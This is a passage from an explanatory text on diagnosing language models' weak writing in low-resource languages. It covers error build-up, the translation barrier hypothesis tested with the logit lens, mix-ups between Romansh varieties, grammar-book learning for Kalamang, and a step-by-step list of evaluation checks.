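The formula assumes that errors are independent, but one error often causes others, because the model continues from its own earlier words. A model that slips into Indonesian in its third word is more likely to write the fourth in Indonesian too. For the same average number of errors, this clustering produces more texts with no errors, and more with many, than the formula predicts. Some tokens are also much easier to get right than others. After *mö*, a Swedish model has few sensible ways to finish the word, so six times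 as many tokens doesn't mean six times as many chances to go wrong.

If errors built up strongly, longer texts should be noticeably worse. Sinanta and colleagues had raters score texts of three lengths. The table shows the average fluency scores for texts produced with a plain request.

| Language | 5 words | 15 words | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.95 | 4.76 |
| Javanese | 3.96 | 4.24 | 4.39 |
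| Minangkabau | 3.50 | 3.56 | 3.42 |
| Acehnese | 3.07 | 2.85 | 2.63 |
| Hitu | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.61 |

Fluency in Acehnese gets worse as the text gets longer, but fluency in Javanese gets better, perhaps because five words leave little room to sound natural. Fluency in Hitu is poor even in five-word sentences. A rating for a whole paragraph doesn't count errors, so we can't rule out that errors build up somewhat with length, but most of the difference between languages is already present in five-word sentences.

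A more precise test is to give the model the correct beginning of a sentence and ask only for the next word. If the model usually gets that word right but goes wrong when it writes the whole sentence itself, its earlier mistakes are causing the later ones. If it gets the word wrong even after a correct beginning, it hasn't learned the word or the right form of it.

### Solving the task but failing to say so

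A model may work out the right answer and then fail to express it in the requested language. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that this accounts for much of models' poor writing in low-resource languages. A language model processes text in a series of layers. They suggest that the middle layers solve the task in a form that depends little on the output language, and the last few layers translate the solution.

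They tested this with single words. The models, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters each, had to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, which makes 108 pairs. To see what a model had worked out before its final layer, Bafna and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. Normally only the last layer's output goes through the step that turns internal numbers into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer:

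probabilities at layer i = softmax(W × norm(output of layer i))

Here *norm* rescales the layer's output, *W* converts it into one score per token, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. If the task is to translate the Spanish *gato* into Marathi and a middle layer gives "cat", the model has represented the word's meaning correctly, even if its final answer is wrong.

Bafna and colleagues then calculated how much of the failure came from the last step:

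share lost in translation = (words right in a middle layer − words right at the end) / words wrong at the end

Suppose that out of 100 words, a model gets 80 right in some middle layer and 40 right at the end. In 40 of the 60 failures, or 67%, the model had found the meaning before it failed. The table gives the actual averages over the target languages.

| Source language | Aya 23 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
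| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

The last step caused more than half of the failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. From Spanish into Marathi, it caused 91% of Llama's failures. Telugu is an exception for Aya, which rarely understood the Telugu word in the first place. It had the meaning in a middle layer for 25% of Telugu words, compared with 85% of Spanish ones. A low-resource language can therefore cause failures when the model reads it or when the model writes it.

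The scoring favours the hypothesis somewhat. A middle-layer answer counted as correct if it matched in any layer and in any of the languages except the source, while the final answer had to match in one particular language. But about 92% of the correct final answers had also appeared in another language at an earlier layer, which supports the idea that models work in two stages. A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters was better at the last step on the four pairs tested, but that step still caused a large share of its failures.

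For a single word, "failing to translate the solution" mostly means lacking the Marathi word. The result is good evidence that models understand more than they can produce, but it doesn't distinguish a faulty mechanism in the last layers from a shortage of vocabulary. It also involves no grammar. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only word translation, and that it is hard to define a correct middle-layer answer for a whole sentence, where the target language's syntax affects the order in which ideas have to appear.

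The logit lens requires access to a model's internal numbers. Anyone can run a cruder check by varying the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. The invented scores below illustrate this check on questions with short factual answers.

| Question in | Answer in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 90% |
| Wolof | English | 80% |
| English | Wolof | 50% |
| Wolof | Wolof | 45% |

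This model scores 10 points lower when it reads Wolof and 40 points lower when it writes it, so most of its difficulty is in producing the language. A Wolof speaker would have to list the acceptable answers beforehand and note which wrong answers use the right word in the wrong form.

### Six varieties of Romansh

Sometimes a model writes good text, but in a neighbouring variety of the language it was supposed to use. Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, studied this in Romansh, which has 40,000 to 60,000 speakers in Switzerland. Five regions have their own written standards, and a sixth, Rumantsch Grischun, is used for official communication. Speakers of one variety often can't understand another. "I didn't say that" is *Quai n'hai jau betg ditg* in Rumantsch Grischun, *Quegl ve jou betga getg* in Sutsilvan and *Que nu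 d'heja dit* in Puter. Most Romansh text on the web is in Rumantsch Grischun, while only about 3% of speakers use Sutsilvan.

Vamvas and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate German into each variety and compared each output with human translations into all six. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Variety requested | Match with that variety | Best match with another variety |
|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 40.3 | 18.4 (Sursilvan) |
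| Sursilvan | 28.0 | 27.2 (Rumantsch Grischun) |
| Vallader | 27.3 | 20.6 (Puter) |
| Puter | 22.0 | 24.6 (Vallader) |
| Surmiran | 16.9 | 21.6 (Rumantsch Grischun) |
| Sutsilvan | 10.6 | 22.0 (Rumantsch Grischun) |

When prompted to write Sutsilvan, Gemini produced text that was closer to Rumantsch Grischun. Gemini 3 Pro did better but still confused the two, with scores of 17.3 and 16.4.

Reading was much less of a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash translated into German, it scored 44.9 BLEU from Sutsilvan and 55.7 from Rumantsch Grischun, measured against the same German text. Vamvas and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference between reading and writing, and call them speculative:

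- Knowledge of related languages helps a model to understand a text more than to write one.
- A language with several standards makes the task ambiguous, because the training text contains many competing forms.
- Text in such languages takes more tokens, so the model makes more choices and its errors build up.

They consider the competing standards especially important here, and the drift towards better-resourced varieties fits that view. A shortage of Sutsilvan text alone could also explain the drift, since a model that lacks a Sutsilvan form has to use one from another variety. The study can't separate these two explanations.

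Its main experiment compared ways to create training data. Vamvas and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, first on human translations and dictionaries alone, and then with translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash added. In one version Gemini translated German text into Romansh, and in another it translated real Romansh text into German. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from German. The average covers all six varieties and a second test of Rumantsch Grischun.

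| System | Sutsilvan | Rumantsch Grischun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.3 | 45.3 | 32.7 |
| NLLB, human data only | 29.2 | 35.9 | 29.2 |
| NLLB, with Gemini's Romansh | 12.1 | 41.4 | 26.6 |
| NLLB, with real Romansh and Gemini's German | 40.6 | 48.1 | 42.5 |

Romansh text generated by Gemini improved results for the official standard but made them much worse for Sutsilvan. A program that identifies Romansh varieties recognised only 17% of the texts meant to be Sutsilvan as Sutsilvan. A Sutsilvan dictionary contained fewer than 60% of the words in these texts, compared with 88.5% of the words in real Sutsilvan. The choice of German text made little difference, since a second collection, from the European Parliament, gave almost the same average.

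The success of the last system also shows that Sutsilvan is no harder to write than the other varieties once a model has been trained on enough real Sutsilvan text. Seventeen native speakers confirmed the improvement in a blind comparison of the best systems. They rated the fine-tuned models well above Gemini 3 Pro for fluency and also preferred them for accuracy, although they agreed less closely about the accuracy of individual documents.

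The same two tools are useful for checking text in any language with several standards. If a text fails to match the requested variety's dictionary but matches a neighbour's, the low score comes from a mix-up of standards. An evaluator who counted the neighbour's endings as ordinary grammatical errors would underestimate the model's knowledge of syntax.

### Learning from a grammar book

If a model fails because it doesn't know the rules, explaining them should help. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. They gave models a linguist's grammar book, a word list and example sentences for Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesia by fewer than 200 people and almost absent from the web. They compared the models with a person who studied the same materials.

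| chrF score | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Human learner | 51.6 | 57.0 |

These are respectable scores for a language the models had almost no prior exposure to. The person's lead over the models was larger when translating into Kalamang, although chrF scores for different languages aren't strictly comparable.

A grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences, and the experiment didn't show which the models had used. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* Almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences, and results were similar for Nepali and Guarani. A small translation model fine-tuned on the examples did about as well as a large model with the whole book. Grammatical information was more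 useful for judging whether sentences are grammatical and for labelling the parts of each word than it was for translation.

This doesn't mean that the models already knew the grammar, because a model may learn the rules without any explanation from example sentences, which show word order and endings as well as vocabulary. The scoring could also hide some of the benefit of explanations, because chrF deducts little for a wrong ending. A fair test would count agreement errors with and without the explanations.

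In the later Romansh study, Vamvas and colleagues added dictionary entries to Gemini's prompt, with a grammatical analysis of each word. For *stos*, the entry gave the German verb for "must" and the form, second person singular. This raised the COMET score for translation into German only slightly, from 91.0 to 91.4. They did not try it for translation into Romansh, where the model needed more help, because the long prompts were too expensive. A few example translations raised Gemini's BLEU score in that direction from 20.4 to 23.6.

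Dictionaries helped much more in Hitu, where the models lacked even basic words. Which resource helps depends on what the model lacks, so a dictionary adds little when the model already interprets nearly every word in a text correctly.

### An order of checks

When a model scores poorly, starting with the quick checks that rule out the most causes can save a lot of work.

1. **Read the output.** Without examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated Romansh into English instead of German and scored 3.2 BLEU. With examples it scored 51.2. COMET fell only from 91.0 to 85.2, because it rewards similar meaning even in the wrong language, so an average score can conceal this fault. Other common faults are refusals, empty replies and explanations added to a translation.

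2. **Have speakers check the test.** They should answer some of the questions and confirm that the reference translations are correct and in the right variety. A model is a poor substitute for them. When Sinanta and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate fluency in Hitu, its scores were 1.19 points too high on average and had a correlation of only 0.15 with human ratings.

3. **Run the same items in English.** If the model fails there too, it lacks the knowledge or the reasoning, or the prompt is unclear.

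4. **Change the language of the question and the answer separately.** This shows whether the loss comes from reading or writing.

5. **Test the words alone, then supply the missing ones.** Any improvement gives a minimum estimate of how much vocabulary contributed. It is only a minimum because a model may misuse a word that it has just met.

6. **Sort the remaining errors.** Wrong endings, wrong order and forms from a neighbouring variety should go in separate groups. If rare forms fail and common ones succeed, the model probably needs more text. If the model's weights are public, minimal pairs can show whether it favours the right form even when it writes the wrong one. The base model is worth testing as well, since post-training can lower these scores.

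7. **Compare forms that are equally common but split differently.** This check comes last because it needs word counts and a large set of errors, and because a user who finds a tokenizer problem can rarely do anything about it except choose another model.
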